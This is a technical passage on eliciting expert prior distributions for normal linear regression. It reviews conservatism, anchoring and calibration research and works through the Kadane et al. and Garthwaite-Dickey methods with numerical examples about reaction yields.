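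Conservatism means revising an opinion by less than Bayes' theorem requires. Ward Edwards, Lawrence Phillips and others studied it in the 1960s with bags of poker chips. Suppose one bag is 70% red and 30% blue, and another is the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips from it, replacing each one. If 8 are red and 4 are blue, the odds that it is the mostly red bag are (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. People typically say 70% to 80%. An answer of 75% would be right if the sample had only about 1.3 more red chips than blue, instead of 4.

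This bias affects every question that asks the expert to suppose that certain data have been observed. The 1980 method uses many such questions, while Garthwaite and Dickey use one, to find the degrees of freedom ν. The expert first says how much two runs under identical conditions typically differ. Suppose she says 5 points. She then imagines that one such pair differed by only 2.5 points, and answers again. If she lowers her answer to 4.57, ν is 5. If she moves only half as far, to about 4.78, ν is about 10, and the prior represents her guess of the error variance as based on twice as much information. Anchoring on her first answer would have the same effect, so the two biases would be hard to tell apart.

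The other way to learn about ν is to ask for quantiles in a tail, where people's judgments are least accurate. Garthwaite and Dickey admit that their question encourages conservatism but say they found nothing better. They suggest repeating the question with several imaginary differences, some smaller and some larger than the expert's first answer, and averaging the results. Averaging would reduce random error but would not remove a consistent tendency to revise too little.

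Kynn (2008), in *The 'heuristics and biases' bias in expert elicitation*, argues that statisticians treat Tversky and Kahneman's work from the 1970s as definitive, although other psychologists disputed it at the time and later research has largely refuted many of its claims. Kynn also says they have almost completely ignored more than a decade of work on framing, models of cognition and the "frequency effect", the finding that people can reason better about "10 cases out of 100" than about "a probability of 10%".

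Defenders of the older work reply that asking for frequencies sometimes improves judgement, sometimes makes it worse and often leaves it about the same. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, had already denied claiming that frequencies make every bias disappear. He objected to heuristics so vague that they "explain everything and nothing". Anchoring is open to this criticism if a researcher can choose the anchor after seeing which way people erred.

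Kynn's criticism is stronger against the psychological explanations than against the hit rates. If 39% of the true values fall outside intervals that should miss only 2%, the intervals are too narrow, whatever the cause. But the criticism does weaken the assumption that a bias found with students and almanac questions will appear in the same form when a chemist predicts yields. The underconfidence in Garthwaite's 1989 experiment is another reason to doubt that assumption.

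### What reduces the errors

Training has some effect on how accurate people's intervals are. Alpert and Raiffa showed their students the results of the first ten questions, urged them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles" and gave them ten new questions. Other researchers gave feedback over several sessions.

| Study | 50% intervals containing the truth, before and after | Truths outside the 1% and 99% quantiles, before and after |
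|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa, groups 2 and 3 | 33%, 44% | 39%, 23% |
| Alpert and Raiffa, group 4 | 36%, 43% | 21%, 9% |
| Schaefer and Borcherding, four sessions | 23%, 38% | 39%, 12% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, five rounds | 39%, 49% | 32%, 20% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, six rounds | 30%, 45% | 46%, 24% |

Both measures improved in every row of the table, although the questions changed between rounds, which may explain part of any single improvement. After training, the 50% intervals were close to correct in some groups, but the tails were still far too short in every group. This is another reason to ask for quartiles.

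The benefit of training is less certain to carry over to a different task. In *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), training improved calibration in the first experiment, and the second found the same pattern with only three sessions. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants used probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training. An afternoon of practice on almanac questions may therefore do little to improve the calibration of a chemist's opinions about yield. Kadane and Lichtenstein suggest that training people to be calibrated may itself be misplaced.

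Practice without such coaching seems to do less. Pratt's expert improved only in the first few days. Pickhardt and Wallace's students made predictions in a simulated factory over 17 "days" and did not improve. They had 7% surprises when predicting one day ahead and 32% when predicting three days ahead. Neither offering them course credit nor giving them scores as feedback changed the number of surprises.

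Asking people to check their intervals can backfire. Hession and McCarthy urged their students to make sure that the range between the quartiles contained half the probability. According to later discussions, most of those who adjusted their answers had narrowed the range, and their hit rate of 25% is among the lowest in the first table. There was no comparison group, so this is only suggestive. It is still a reason for caution about the similar check in Dstl's guide, because an expert who is too sure of her median will overestimate the probability that the range around it contains the true value.

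O'Hagan asks for outer bounds before the median to guard against anchoring, but in an experiment by Selvidge, the opposite order produced more accurate extreme quantiles. When people gave the median and quartiles first, 8% of the true values fell outside their 1% and 99% quantiles, compared with 16% when they gave the extremes first. However, O'Hagan mostly leaves the bounds out of the fit, so the order matters to his method mainly through its effect on the median and quartiles, which Selvidge's percentages don't measure.

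Asking for probabilities instead of quantiles has stronger support, though not from every study. Seaver and colleagues asked one group for probabilities about fixed values, such as the probability that Canada had more than 25 million people in 1973. Only 5% of the true values fell outside the resulting 1% and 99% quantiles, compared with 34% for the group that stated the quantiles directly. The groups were very small, and the five values given for each quantity may have helped people guess the answer. Pitz found a difference in the same direction with 44 students, but Murphy and Winkler found the reverse with nine forecasters.

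In a variant, the expert chooses her own range and then states her confidence in it. *Expert opinion in statistical models* (Kuhnert, Hayes and colleagues, 2009) describes its use with seven experts, who estimated the proportion of Indian mango orchards infested with seed weevils. Each gave a best guess, a lower and an upper bound and a level of confidence, and the analysts converted all the ranges to 80% intervals. With normal distributions, for example, widening a 60% range by a factor of 1.52 gives an 80% interval. The conversion puts the experts on a common scale, but it assumes that their stated confidence is accurate. If an expert's 60% ranges contain the truth only 40% of the time, her converted 80% intervals will contain it about 58% of the time.

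Showing an expert what her answers imply can reveal a much larger error than an interval that is too narrow. Kuhnert and colleagues describe a fish biologist whose opinion was used to estimate how many longtail tuna live in a given area. The biologist described the lengths of the tuna that nets catch and the lengths of those in the whole population. Together, the two answers implied that a net caught only 0.4% of the fish that could reach it, which led to a quite unrealistic estimate of 137.9 tuna per square kilometre. A graph of the answers led to a discussion, which revealed that the biologist had been relying on a large set of Taiwanese catch records. The revised answers gave 1.81 per square kilometre. Nobody had a true count to compare this with, so the example shows that feedback can expose an absurd implication, but not that the final interval was the right width.

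The remaining option is to widen the expert's intervals by formula. Gelman's factor of about 1.5 would suit Alpert and Raiffa's students, whose 50% intervals contained the truth 33% of the time. It would make the forecasters' intervals less accurate, raising their hit rate from 54% to roughly 75%. It would also worsen the intervals of Garthwaite's 1989 subjects, which were already too wide. Lichtenstein and colleagues add that experts who find out about the correction may change their answers to compensate.

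They also object that corrected probabilities no longer obey the laws of probability. For example, the corrected probabilities of several outcomes, one of which must occur, may not add up to one. This objection has less force for a regression prior, because multiplying the whole matrix U by 2.25 makes every credible interval for a coefficient 1.5 times as wide and still gives a valid distribution. But the statistician lacks a good reason to choose 1.5 for this particular expert.

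### Testing the experts themselves

Roger Cooke's "classical model" tests each expert on questions from her own field whose answers the analysts know or will learn. Experts typically give the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible values into four ranges with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If an expert is well calibrated, about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers to 20 questions should fall in the four ranges. If 5 fall in each, half of the true answers lie outside her 90% intervals. A result that bad would occur about once in 7,000 tests if her probabilities were correct.

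Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the method combines this measure of calibration with a score for how informative each expert's answers are. The analyst uses the combined scores to weight the experts when pooling their opinions. The method leaves each expert's interval unchanged, so it helps the analyst choose among several experts but does not correct a single expert's answers.

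Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) list 49 studies since 2006 in which professionals answered questions from their own fields. These professionals' answers are more relevant to elicitation than students' answers to almanac questions. But they cannot show whether the old hit rates for 50% intervals still hold, because experts who give only the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles never state their quartiles. For 50% intervals, a statistician still has to rely mainly on experiments from before 1990.

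## Asking for predictions: the method of Kadane and colleagues

Kadane, Dickey, Winkler, Smith and Peters published their method in 1980 as *Interactive elicitation of opinion for a normal linear model*. The expert predicts outcomes at several design points. The interviewer then makes up results, asks her to treat them as real, and asks for new predictions. She never has to think about a coefficient, a variance or a correlation, because the statistician works out b, U, w and ν from her predictions. However, the method needs tail quantiles and revised opinions, and people are bad at giving either.

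Two of the five had already argued for predictive questions. Winkler, Smith and Kulkarni (1978), in *Adaptive Forecasting Models Based on Predictive Distributions*, point out that models and their parameters are hard to think about intuitively. Once an expert has given predictive distributions, fitting a model to them is much like fitting a model to observations, and the statistician can fit several models to the same answers. They used a linear model with normal errors to forecast the fatigue life of asphalt pavements.

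In *Eliciting judgements about uncertain population means and variances*, Alhussain and Oakley (2017) accept only part of this argument. They believe experts would be willing to judge a mean or median directly, but not a variance, which is more abstract.

The following example uses invented answers. An expert predicts the percentage yield of a reaction at 360, 400 and 440 °C, with everything else fixed. The factor x is −1, 0 and 1 at these temperatures, so β₁ is the average yield at 400 °C and β₂ is the change in yield per 40 °C.

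| Temperature | x | Median | Upper quartile | 0.9375 quantile | Tail ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 °C | −1 | 18 | 22 | 28 | 2.50 |
| 400 °C | 0 | 27 | 30 | 35 | 2.67 |
| 440 °C | 1 | 30 | 34 | 40 | 2.50 |

The expert reaches the 0.9375 quantile by repeated bisection. After giving her upper quartile, she supposes that the yield is above it and splits that range into two equally likely parts, which gives the 0.875 quantile. She then splits the range above the 0.875 quantile in the same way, which gives the 0.9375 quantile.

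### The best guesses of the coefficients

The statistician treats the medians as if they were data and fits a line to them by least squares:

b = (X′X)⁻¹X′y

Here y contains the medians, and each row of X contains a 1 for the constant and the value of x at one design point. With three equally spaced points, the constant is the average of the medians and the slope is half the difference between the outer two. So b is (25, 6), and the slope of 6 corresponds to a rise of 0.15 points per degree.

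The fitted line gives 19, 25 and 31, which differ from the expert's medians by one or two points. The differences may be noise in her answers, or she may believe that the yield levels off at high temperatures. If she does, the statistician can add a squared term and ask about more temperatures. According to Elfadaly, the method is more flexible than Garthwaite and Dickey's, which cannot handle polynomial terms or categorical factors.

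This step has the best experimental support. Garthwaite and Dickey cite research in which people predicted an outcome from several factors, and a linear model usually described their predictions quite well. When the experimenter knew the true relationship, people could also learn to use linear factors appropriately. One weakness is that ordinary least squares gives every median the same weight, even if the expert knows far more about one temperature than the others.

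### Degrees of freedom from the tail

The hyperparameter ν measures how much the expert knows about the error variance σ². If she knew σ² exactly, her prediction given the coefficients would be a normal distribution. If she is unsure, it is a mixture of narrow normal distributions, for small values of σ², and wide ones, for large values. The wide ones put extra probability far from the centre, so uncertainty about σ² makes the tails heavier.

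The method measures this with the ratio

(0.9375 quantile − median) ÷ (upper quartile − median)

Subtracting the median removes the location of the distribution, and dividing by the distance to the quartile removes its scale. The result depends only on ν, which is the same at every design point.

| ν | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail ratio | 5.03 | 3.13 | 2.76 | 2.61 | 2.53 | 2.39 | 2.33 | 2.30 | 2.27 |

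No t-distribution has a ratio below 2.27, so the method raises any lower ratio to 2.27. It then averages the ratios over the design points and chooses the ν whose ratio is closest to that average. The expert's ratios average 2.56, which gives ν = 5.

Small changes in the tail answers have a large effect on ν. If the expert had put all three 0.9375 quantiles one percentage point lower, at 27, 34 and 39, ν would be more than 50. If she had put them one point higher, ν would be 3. One point is a small error for a quantile this far into the tail. Garthwaite and Dickey report that Kadane and colleagues often got estimates of ν that were extreme and presumably wrong.

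Averaging over design points does not fully solve this, because the floor of 2.27 makes the errors lopsided. Suppose an expert's real beliefs are normal, but her ratios are 0.3 too high half the time and 0.3 too low the other half. The method leaves the high ones at 2.57 but raises the low ones from 1.97 to 2.27. The average is then 2.42, which gives ν = 8 instead of infinity.

Alhussain and Oakley doubt that experts can allow for their uncertainty about σ² when they predict an outcome. An expert might instead pick one plausible value of σ² and predict as if it were correct. Her ratios would then be close to 2.27, and ν would be large no matter how unsure she was about σ².

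Statisticians can avoid these problems and keep the rest of the method. Elfadaly and Garthwaite note that the 0.9375 quantiles are needed only for the error variance, so eliciting that variance differently would make them unnecessary.

### Building the spread matrix from hypothetical data

The next step is to find out how the expert's beliefs about different temperatures are connected. The aim is to construct a matrix S that describes the joint predictive distribution of the three outcomes, with their individual spreads on the diagonal.

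The first entry comes from the expert's original answers at 360 °C. Her upper quartile is 4 points above her median. The upper quartile of a standard t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom is 0.727, so the spread is (4 ÷ 0.727)², or 30.3.

She now supposes that a run at 360 °C has yielded 24%, which is 6 points above her median. She raises her median at 400 °C from 27 to 30 and gives a new upper quartile of 32.5. She also raises her median at 440 °C from 30 to 32.

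Her median at 400 °C rose by half of the 6-point surprise, so the entry linking 360 and 400 °C is half of 30.3, or 15.1. Her median at 440 °C rose by a third of the surprise, so the entry linking 360 and 440 °C is a third of 30.3, or 10.1.

The spread at 400 °C is the sum of two parts. The first is the uncertainty that a result at 360 °C would remove, which is 0.5² × 30.3 = 7.6. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, which we calculate from her new interval, where the upper quartile is 2.5 points above the median. Dividing 2.5 by 0.718, the quartile for 6 degrees of freedom (the imagined run adds one), and squaring gives a conditional spread of 12.1. A small correction reduces this to 11.8, so the total is 19.3.

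The correction is needed because a surprising result also affects what the expert should believe about σ². With i imagined results, the general formula for the new diagonal entry is

new spread = g′Sg + conditional spread × (ν + i) ÷ (ν + Q)

Here S is the part of the matrix built so far. The vector g contains the weights the expert gives to the earlier surprises, in this case just 0.5. Q measures how surprising the imagined results are. For a single result, it is the squared surprise divided by the spread, or 6² ÷ 30.3 = 1.19.

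If the imagined yield had been 38% instead of 24%, Q would have been 13.2. A coherent expert would then have to give an interval at 400 °C about 1.7 times as wide as after a yield of 24%. This is because the conjugate prior ties uncertainty about the coefficients to σ², so a result far from her prediction suggests that σ² is large.

Alhussain and Oakley question this link. Their example is a runner's times over 5 km. Someone who knows nothing about the runner may think the average is anywhere from 15 minutes to an hour, and may expect a faster runner's times to vary less. Someone who knows the runner has a much narrower range in mind, and learning the exact average might hardly change her opinion about the variation. They argue that the better informed the expert is, the less reason there is for her beliefs about the average and the variation to be dependent.

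To complete the matrix, the expert keeps the 24% in mind and also supposes that a run at 400 °C has yielded 34%. This is 4 points above her current median there. She raises her median at 440 °C from 32 to 34 and gives an upper quartile of 37.5. Her two revisions at 440 °C determine the weights g₁ and g₂ that she gives to the results at 360 and 400 °C:

6g₁ + 3g₂ = 2

6g₁ + 7g₂ = 4

The right-hand sides are the total rises in her median at 440 °C, 2 points after the first imagined run and 4 after both. On the left, the 6 is the surprise at 360 °C, the 3 is how far the first run raised her expectation at 400 °C, and the 7 is how far the imagined yield of 34% lies above her original median of 27. Subtracting one equation from the other gives g₂ = 1/2, and substituting back gives g₁ = 1/12. The entry linking 400 and 440 °C is therefore 15.1 ÷ 12 + 19.3 ÷ 2 = 10.9. The same formula as before gives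 the last spread, 6.3 + 22.5 = 28.8.

| S | 360 °C | 400 °C | 440 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 °C | 30.3 | 15.1 | 10.1 |
| 400 °C | 15.1 | 19.3 | 10.9 |
| 440 °C | 10.1 | 10.9 | 28.8 |

The imagined yield must differ from the expert's current median. If the second run had yielded exactly 30%, she would have had no reason to change her mind, so both equations would have had the same left-hand side and the statistician could not have found the weights.

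### Why the matrix is always valid

Like a correlation matrix, S has to be positive-definite, so every weighted combination of the outcomes (such as the yield at 440 °C minus the yield at 360 °C) must have a spread greater than zero. The 1980 method ensures this by adding one outcome at a time. Each new outcome consists of a part that the earlier outcomes predict and a remainder that they don't. The remainder has a positive spread because the expert's conditional interval has some width, and no combination of earlier outcomes can cancel it, so adding a row keeps the matrix positive-definite. Since the first entry is positive, the whole matrix is positive-definite whatever medians the expert gives.

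This guarantee only means that the answers obey the laws of probability. It doesn't mean that they represent the expert's beliefs accurately.

### Problems with revised opinions

The method keeps adding imagined results and never withdraws any. Elfadaly and Garthwaite quote the 1980 paper's reason, that "asking the experimenter to forget would impose too great a psychological burden". The imagined data also have to be believable. Alhussain and Oakley doubt that an expert reacts to imagined data as she would to real data, or that she gives the imagined data exactly the weight Bayes' theorem requires.

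Conservatism affects S in two ways. If the expert had raised her median at 400 °C by only 1.5 points instead of 3, the entry linking 360 and 400 °C would have been 7.6 instead of 15.1, and the outcomes would have seemed much less closely related. If she had raised her median by the full 3 points but kept her interval as wide as before, with an upper quartile of 33, the spread at 400 °C would have been 24.5 instead of 19.3.

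Her original upper quartile at 400 °C was 3 points above the median, which implies a spread of (3 ÷ 0.727)² = 17.0. The method uses this quartile to estimate ν but not to build S, although the quartile is probably more reliable than an interval based on imagined data. Hosack describes a remedy that Al-Awadhi and Garthwaite proposed in 1998. They keep the correlations from the 1980 method but rescale the matrix to match the spreads from the expert's unconditional answers, and the result is still positive-definite. In the example, the diagonal would become 30.3, 17.0 and 30.3.

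If the expert gives only upper quantiles, neither version uses her lower quartile. Suppose she believes that the yield at 360 °C is unlikely to fall far below 18%, and would have put her lower quartile at 16. Half the distance between her quartiles would be 3 points instead of 4, and the spread would be 17.0 instead of 30.3. The method would miss the skew in her opinion and nearly double the spread.

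Mistakes also carry over from one step to the next. For example, every spread depends on ν, because the statistician divides by a quartile of the t-distribution. The first entry of S would have been 27.3 with ν = 3 and 34.7 with ν = 50. Hahn, in *Re-examining informative prior elicitation through the lens of MCMC*, similarly criticizes methods that force later answers to agree with earlier ones, since forcing agreement only makes sense if the earlier answers were right.

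### Separating error from uncertainty about the average

The matrix S mixes the expert's uncertainty about the average yield at each temperature with the random error of single runs. To separate the two, the expert imagines two runs at the same design point.

Suppose the first run at 360 °C yields 24%, when she expected 18%. She would still predict 18% for the second run if she thought the difference was entirely due to random error, and 24% if she thought there was no random error. She actually predicts 22%, so she attributes two thirds of the difference to the average and one third to random error. The estimate of w is therefore a third of 30.3, or 10.1.

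She answers the same kind of question at the other temperatures, with the earlier imagined results still in force:

| Temperature | Her median before the run | Imagined yield | Her prediction for a repeat | Remaining spread | Estimate of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 °C | 18 | 24 | 22 | 30.3 | 10.1 |
| 400 °C | 30 | 34 | 32 | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| 440 °C | 34 | 40 | 38 | 22.5 | 7.5 |

The remaining spread is the part of the diagonal entry of S that is left once the earlier results are known. The three estimates of the error variance average 7.8, so repeated runs should differ from their average by about 2.8 points. The model assumes that this variance is the same at every temperature, so the estimates should have been equal, and their differences give some idea of how consistent her answers are.

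### From predictions to coefficients

The prior for the coefficients and the matrix S are related by S = XUX′ + wI, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The statistician subtracts the error and converts what is left from outcomes to coefficients:

U = (X′X)⁻¹X′(S − wI)X(X′X)⁻¹

In the example, the diagonal entries of U are 14.1 for the constant and 5.8 for the slope, and the off-diagonal entry is −1.0. The 50% credible interval for the average yield at 400 °C is 25 ± 0.727 × √14.1, or 22.3% to 27.7%. For the slope it is 4.2 to 7.8 points per 40 °C.

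Experts who are conservative, revising their predictions too little when asked about repeated runs, may end up with a prior that is too confident about the slope, even if all their original intervals were the right width. If the expert had moved only half as far each time, predicting 20%, 31% and 36% for the repeats, she would have attributed more of each surprise to error, and w would have been 14.7. The entry of U for the slope would have fallen from 5.8 to 2.4, and the 50% interval would have narrowed to between 4.9 and 7.1.

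In an extreme case, U can be invalid. Elfadaly proves that S is positive-definite, but U depends on S − wI. In the example, the entry for the slope is 9.7 − w/2, which is negative if w is more than about 19.4. This would happen if the expert moved by less than a tenth of the surprise each time.

The analyst can also check whether the finished prior reproduces the expert's original answers. For single runs at the three temperatures, it gives upper quartiles of 23.0, 28.4 and 34.7, while the expert said 22, 30 and 34. The largest difference is at 400 °C, mainly because the straight line lowered her median there from 27 to 25. She could accept the new values, change some of her answers or decide that a straight line was the wrong model.

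### The number of questions

The expert gave 20 answers in this example. She gave four quantiles at each temperature (including the 0.875 quantile, which is used only to elicit the next one), three revised medians, two revised upper quartiles and three predictions for repeated runs. These answers determined seven numbers: two in b, three in U, and w and ν. With ten design points, she would have to give 104 answers, 45 of them revised medians. Hosack reports that Cooney and White complained in 2023 about how many quantiles the method needs.

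Elfadaly and Garthwaite cite Kadane and Wolfson in support of asking more than the minimum number of questions, to get several estimates of each hyperparameter and reconcile them. An error in one answer then does less damage, and disagreements between the estimates become visible, as they did for w. But more answers cannot correct a bias that affects all of them in the same direction, as conservatism does.

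Kadane and Wolfson distinguish general methods, which work for a class of problems, from application-specific ones, which are useful only once. The 1980 method is general because the same questions and formulas apply to any normal linear model. Elfadaly mentions two further examples of its use, in reviews by Kadane and Wolfson and by Daneshkhah and Oakley.

Later statisticians have mostly reused the method's way of building a matrix from hypothetical data. Elfadaly and Garthwaite adapted it in 2020 for outcomes that fall into several categories. Hosack's method also adds imagined results one after another, and the expert never has to forget them. However, the expert gives only new medians after each result, because experts find it harder to revise an interval than to give one in the first place.

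## Letting the expert choose the conditions: the Garthwaite and Dickey method

In 1988 Garthwaite and Dickey published a method that requires no tail quantiles and only one imagined result. The expert still predicts outcomes, but he also chooses some of the conditions for his predictions. The interviewer fixes a few factors, and the expert sets the rest at the values where he could predict the yield most accurately. These choices provide the correlations that the 1980 method gets from a long series of imagined results.

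Garthwaite and Dickey designed the method for research chemists, who can set temperatures, pressures and quantities. Staff at Imperial Chemical Industries in Runcorn helped to test it, and a program in Microsoft Basic ran the interview on a microcomputer. The main example, published in 1991 in the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*, is the interview with the fluoride chemist. He had used an earlier version of the program and knew what questions to expect, so a newcomer would probably have found the interview harder.

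### The difference between two runs

The interview covers the error variance separately from the coefficients. The chemist imagines two runs at the same design point. The coefficients affect both runs equally, whatever their values, so any difference between the two yields comes from random error. He gives 5 points as k₁, his median for the absolute difference.

Each run contributes w to the spread of the difference, so the difference has a t-distribution with centre zero and spread 2w, and k₁ is its upper quartile. That gives k₁ = qν√(2w), or

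w = ½(k₁/qν)²

To find ν, the program told him to suppose that the two runs differed by only 2.5 points, half as much as he had expected. He then gave 4.5 as his median, k₂, for the difference between another pair of runs.

A small difference suggests that σ² is small, and an expert who was unsure of σ² should lower his answer more than one who was sure. Under the model, an imagined difference z adds one degree of freedom and changes w to (νw + z²/2)/(ν + 1). Dividing the equation for k₁ by the matching one for k₂ removes w, and with z = k₁/2 the result is

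k₁/k₂ = (qν/qν₊₁) × √((ν + 1)/(ν + qν²/4))

where qν₊₁ is the upper quartile for ν + 1 degrees of freedom. The chemist's ratio was 5/4.5, or 1.11. The program looks this up in a short table, where the ratio is 1.164 for ν = 3, 1.095 for ν = 5 and 1.067 for ν = 7. The nearest entry is ν = 5, so w = ½(5/0.727)² = 23.7. The table skips ν = 4, and solving the equation exactly would have given about 4.3.

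| k₂, if k₁ is 5 | ν | w |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 3.0 | 21.4 |
| 4.5 | 4.3 | 23.1 |
| 4.7 | 7.3 | 24.8 |
| 4.9 | 22 | 26.6 |
| 5.0 | infinite | 27.5 |

The estimate of w is fairly safe because it depends mostly on k₁, but the estimate of ν is sensitive to small changes in the expert's answer. If the chemist had said 4.7 instead of 4.5, ν would have been about 7. An expert who rounds to the nearest half point can say 4, 4.5 or 5, which correspond to 2, 4.3 and infinitely many degrees of freedom.

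Garthwaite and Dickey reply that the exact value of ν matters little when it is large, since the t-distribution is then close to normal. They also suggest that an expert who anchors on k₁ makes smaller errors when the adjustment is small. This is a fair defence for intervals for the coefficients, but ν also determines how much weight w has against real data in estimating σ². A prior with ν = 22 gives w about three times as much weight as one with ν = 7.

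### Sixteen imagined differences

Elfadaly and Garthwaite object that two answers are the minimum needed to determine two hyperparameters, so the interview would not reveal a mistake. They also report that experts occasionally thought a single imagined difference was too small to change their beliefs. An expert who thinks this repeats k₁, which makes ν infinite.

Their extension, from 2011, uses five sets of imagined differences, with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 members. Each set includes the one before, so the expert never has to forget anything. After each set she gives a new median k. For a set of m differences z₁, …, zₘ, the equation becomes

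k₁/k = (qν/qν₊ₘ) × √((ν + m)/(ν + qν² × Σ(zᵢ/k₁)²))

The first difference is again k₁/2. The program draws the others at random so that their typical size is also about k₁/2, and it redraws any batch that makes the differences too large on average. Arrows on the screen show the differences and their median, and vertical lines show the expert's original and latest answers. She clicks on a new value between two limits, which correspond to ν = 1 and ν = 50.

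Larger sets of imagined differences make the estimate of ν less sensitive to small errors in the expert's answer. With k₁ = 5 and one imagined difference, experts with ν = 5 and ν = 10 should answer 4.57 and 4.78, only 0.21 apart. With sixteen differences whose root mean square is 3.7 points, they should answer 3.20 and 3.62, which are twice as far apart.

However, conservatism does more damage with the larger sets. If an expert with ν = 5 moves only half as far as she should, the method gives a ν of about 21 from those sixteen differences, compared with about 10 from a single difference.

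In Elfadaly's example, the five estimates of ν were 3.7, 3.1, 4.5, 4.4 and 2.7. The program lists the estimates, lets the expert change any answer that looks out of line, and takes the geometric mean of the estimates, here 3.6. The estimates agree well considering how much ν can vary, but they are not independent because the expert sees her previous answer each time. Elfadaly and Garthwaite later published the procedure in *Eliciting prior distributions for extra parameters in some generalized linear models* (2015), together with one for outcomes that follow a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution for positive quantities.

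### The conditions he can predict best

For the coefficients, the program asks the chemist to imagine that he must run an experiment and predict its yield beforehand, with a larger reward for a more accurate prediction. Some factors must take stated values, and he may choose the rest. He should choose the design point at which his uncertainty is smallest, given the fixed values. This is called the constrained minimum variance (CMV) point.

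He chose the first point freely. The program then fixed one more factor each time.

| Point | Temperature (°C) | Contact time (seconds) | Gas 1 (%) | Gas 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 425 (fixed) | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 425 (fixed) | 7.75 (fixed) | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 425 (fixed) | 7.75 (fixed) | 4 (fixed) | 3 |
| 5 | 425 (fixed) | 7.75 (fixed) | 4 (fixed) | 1.75 (fixed) |

The program moves each newly fixed factor away from the expert's last choice by between a quarter and a half of its range. At point 2, for example, the chemist chose 5 seconds, just below the middle of his range of 1 to 10, so at point 3 the program fixed the time three quarters of the way up. The distance is a compromise, because opinions about a coefficient were more accurate in Garthwaite's 1989 experiment when the settings were well apart, but a long move takes the expert into conditions he knows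 less about.

An expert whose knowledge comes entirely from a regression on past runs can predict best at the average conditions of those runs. If someone fixes the temperature at 425 °C, he can predict best with the other factors at the values that usually went with 425 °C. His choices therefore show which conditions went together in his experience, and that pattern determines the correlations between his coefficients.

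Garthwaite and Dickey report that experts in their experiments could perform this task, but it is hard to check whether the conditions an expert chooses are really those where the expert's predictions are most accurate. An expert might instead choose the conditions that give the best yield, or those where repeated runs vary least. Under the linear model with constant error variance, neither criterion is related to the CMV point.

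### Why the changes are uncorrelated

The expert's uncertainty about the average yield at a CMV point is uncorrelated with his uncertainty about how the yield would change if any free factor changed. The method depends on this property.

Suppose the chemist thinks that if the yield at point 1 is higher than expected, the gain from a longer contact time is probably higher too. Some of his uncertainty would then cancel at a slightly shorter time, so he could predict the yield more accurately there, and point 1 would not have been his best point. If the correlation were negative, a slightly longer time would lead to the same contradiction.

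In symbols, let S be the spread of the yield at the CMV point, S₍d₎ the spread of the change over a permitted step, and C the entry that links the two. After a fraction t of the step, the spread of the yield is

S + 2tC + t²S₍d₎

For small t, the middle term outweighs the last one, so the spread would fall below S in one direction unless C were zero. With C = 0 and a full step, the spread at the new point is S + S₍d₎. The range between the quartiles is proportional to the square root of the spread, so

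(range of the yield)² = (range of the previous yield)² + (range of the change)²

The later changes involve only factors that were free at the earlier points, so the changes are also uncorrelated with each other. Garthwaite and Dickey's method for factors that may have no effect relies on the same property.

The argument holds only if the expert could have chosen values on either side of those at point 1, and the chemist may not have been able to. He set both gases at 1% there, the bottom of his range. If he could have predicted better at 0.5%, his uncertainty at point 1 could be positively correlated with the effect of adding gas. The range at point 2 should then be wider than the rule allows. Garthwaite and Dickey require the region to be large enough for the task to work, and it is not clear that this one was.

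### Getting the answers to agree

At each point the chemist gives a median and quartiles for the long-run average yield. From point 2 on, he also gives them for the change from the previous point. Hosack credits Garthwaite and Dickey with making the task easier by asking about long-run averages.

The median change must equal the difference between the two median yields, and the ranges must satisfy the equation above. The program uses these two rules to propose values. In the table, † marks a proposed value that the chemist accepted.

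| Point | Average yield: lower quartile, median, upper quartile | Change from the previous point: lower quartile, median, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22, 24, 26 | |
| 2 | 36, 40, 43 | 11.9†, 16†, 17.6† |
| 3 | 39.4†, 43, 46.6† | 2, 3†, 4 |
| 4 | 59.8†, 66, 72.2† | 17, 23†, 27 |
| 5 | 51.0†, 59, 64 | −9, −7†, −5 |

The program elicits the medians first. The chemist estimated an average yield of 40% at point 2, so the program calculated a change of 16 points and asked whether that matched his opinion. If he had said no, he would have given his own figure for the change and the program would have proposed a new yield to match, and so on until he accepted both numbers. In practice he accepted every median change the program proposed.

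The quartiles needed more revision. At point 2 he first put the quartiles of the change at 11 and 18, a range of 7. The range at point 1 was 4, so the range at point 2 had to be √(4² + 7²) = 8.06, and the program proposed quartiles of about 36 and 44 for the yield. He changed these to 36 and 43, a range of 7, so the range of the change had to be √(7² − 4²) = 5.74. The program proposed 11.9 and 17.6, which kept the lopsided shape of his first answer, and he agreed.

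At point 5 the program proposed quartiles of 52.5 and 65.5 for the yield. The expert lowered the upper quartile to 64, and the program then lowered the other to 51 to keep the interquartile range at 13.

Sometimes an expert gives a new point a range no wider than the one he gave the previous point. The rule then leaves nothing for the uncertainty about the change, and no proposal can fix this. The program explains that if he can really predict better at the new point, he should have chosen it earlier. It shows him the design points and his quartiles so that he can decide which answers to change. He must then repeat everything that came after them.

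Garthwaite and Dickey found this pattern typical of experts, who rarely altered a proposed median change but often revised quartiles. They suggest that experts may accept the medians readily because their opinions are imprecise, but anchoring on the displayed number would produce much the same pattern. The chemist did reject some proposals, though 11 of the 27 values in the table came from the program.

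### From the answers to b and U

Each median gives one equation. The program starts from the last change, where only the second gas moved, and works backwards:

- From point 4 to 5: −1.25β₅ = −7, so β₅ = 5.60.
- From point 3 to 4: 2β₄ + β₅ = 23, so β₄ = 8.70.
- From point 2 to 3: 2.75β₃ = 3, so β₃ = 1.09.
- From point 1 to 2: 25β₂ − 2β₃ + β₄ + β₅ = 16, so β₂ = 0.155.
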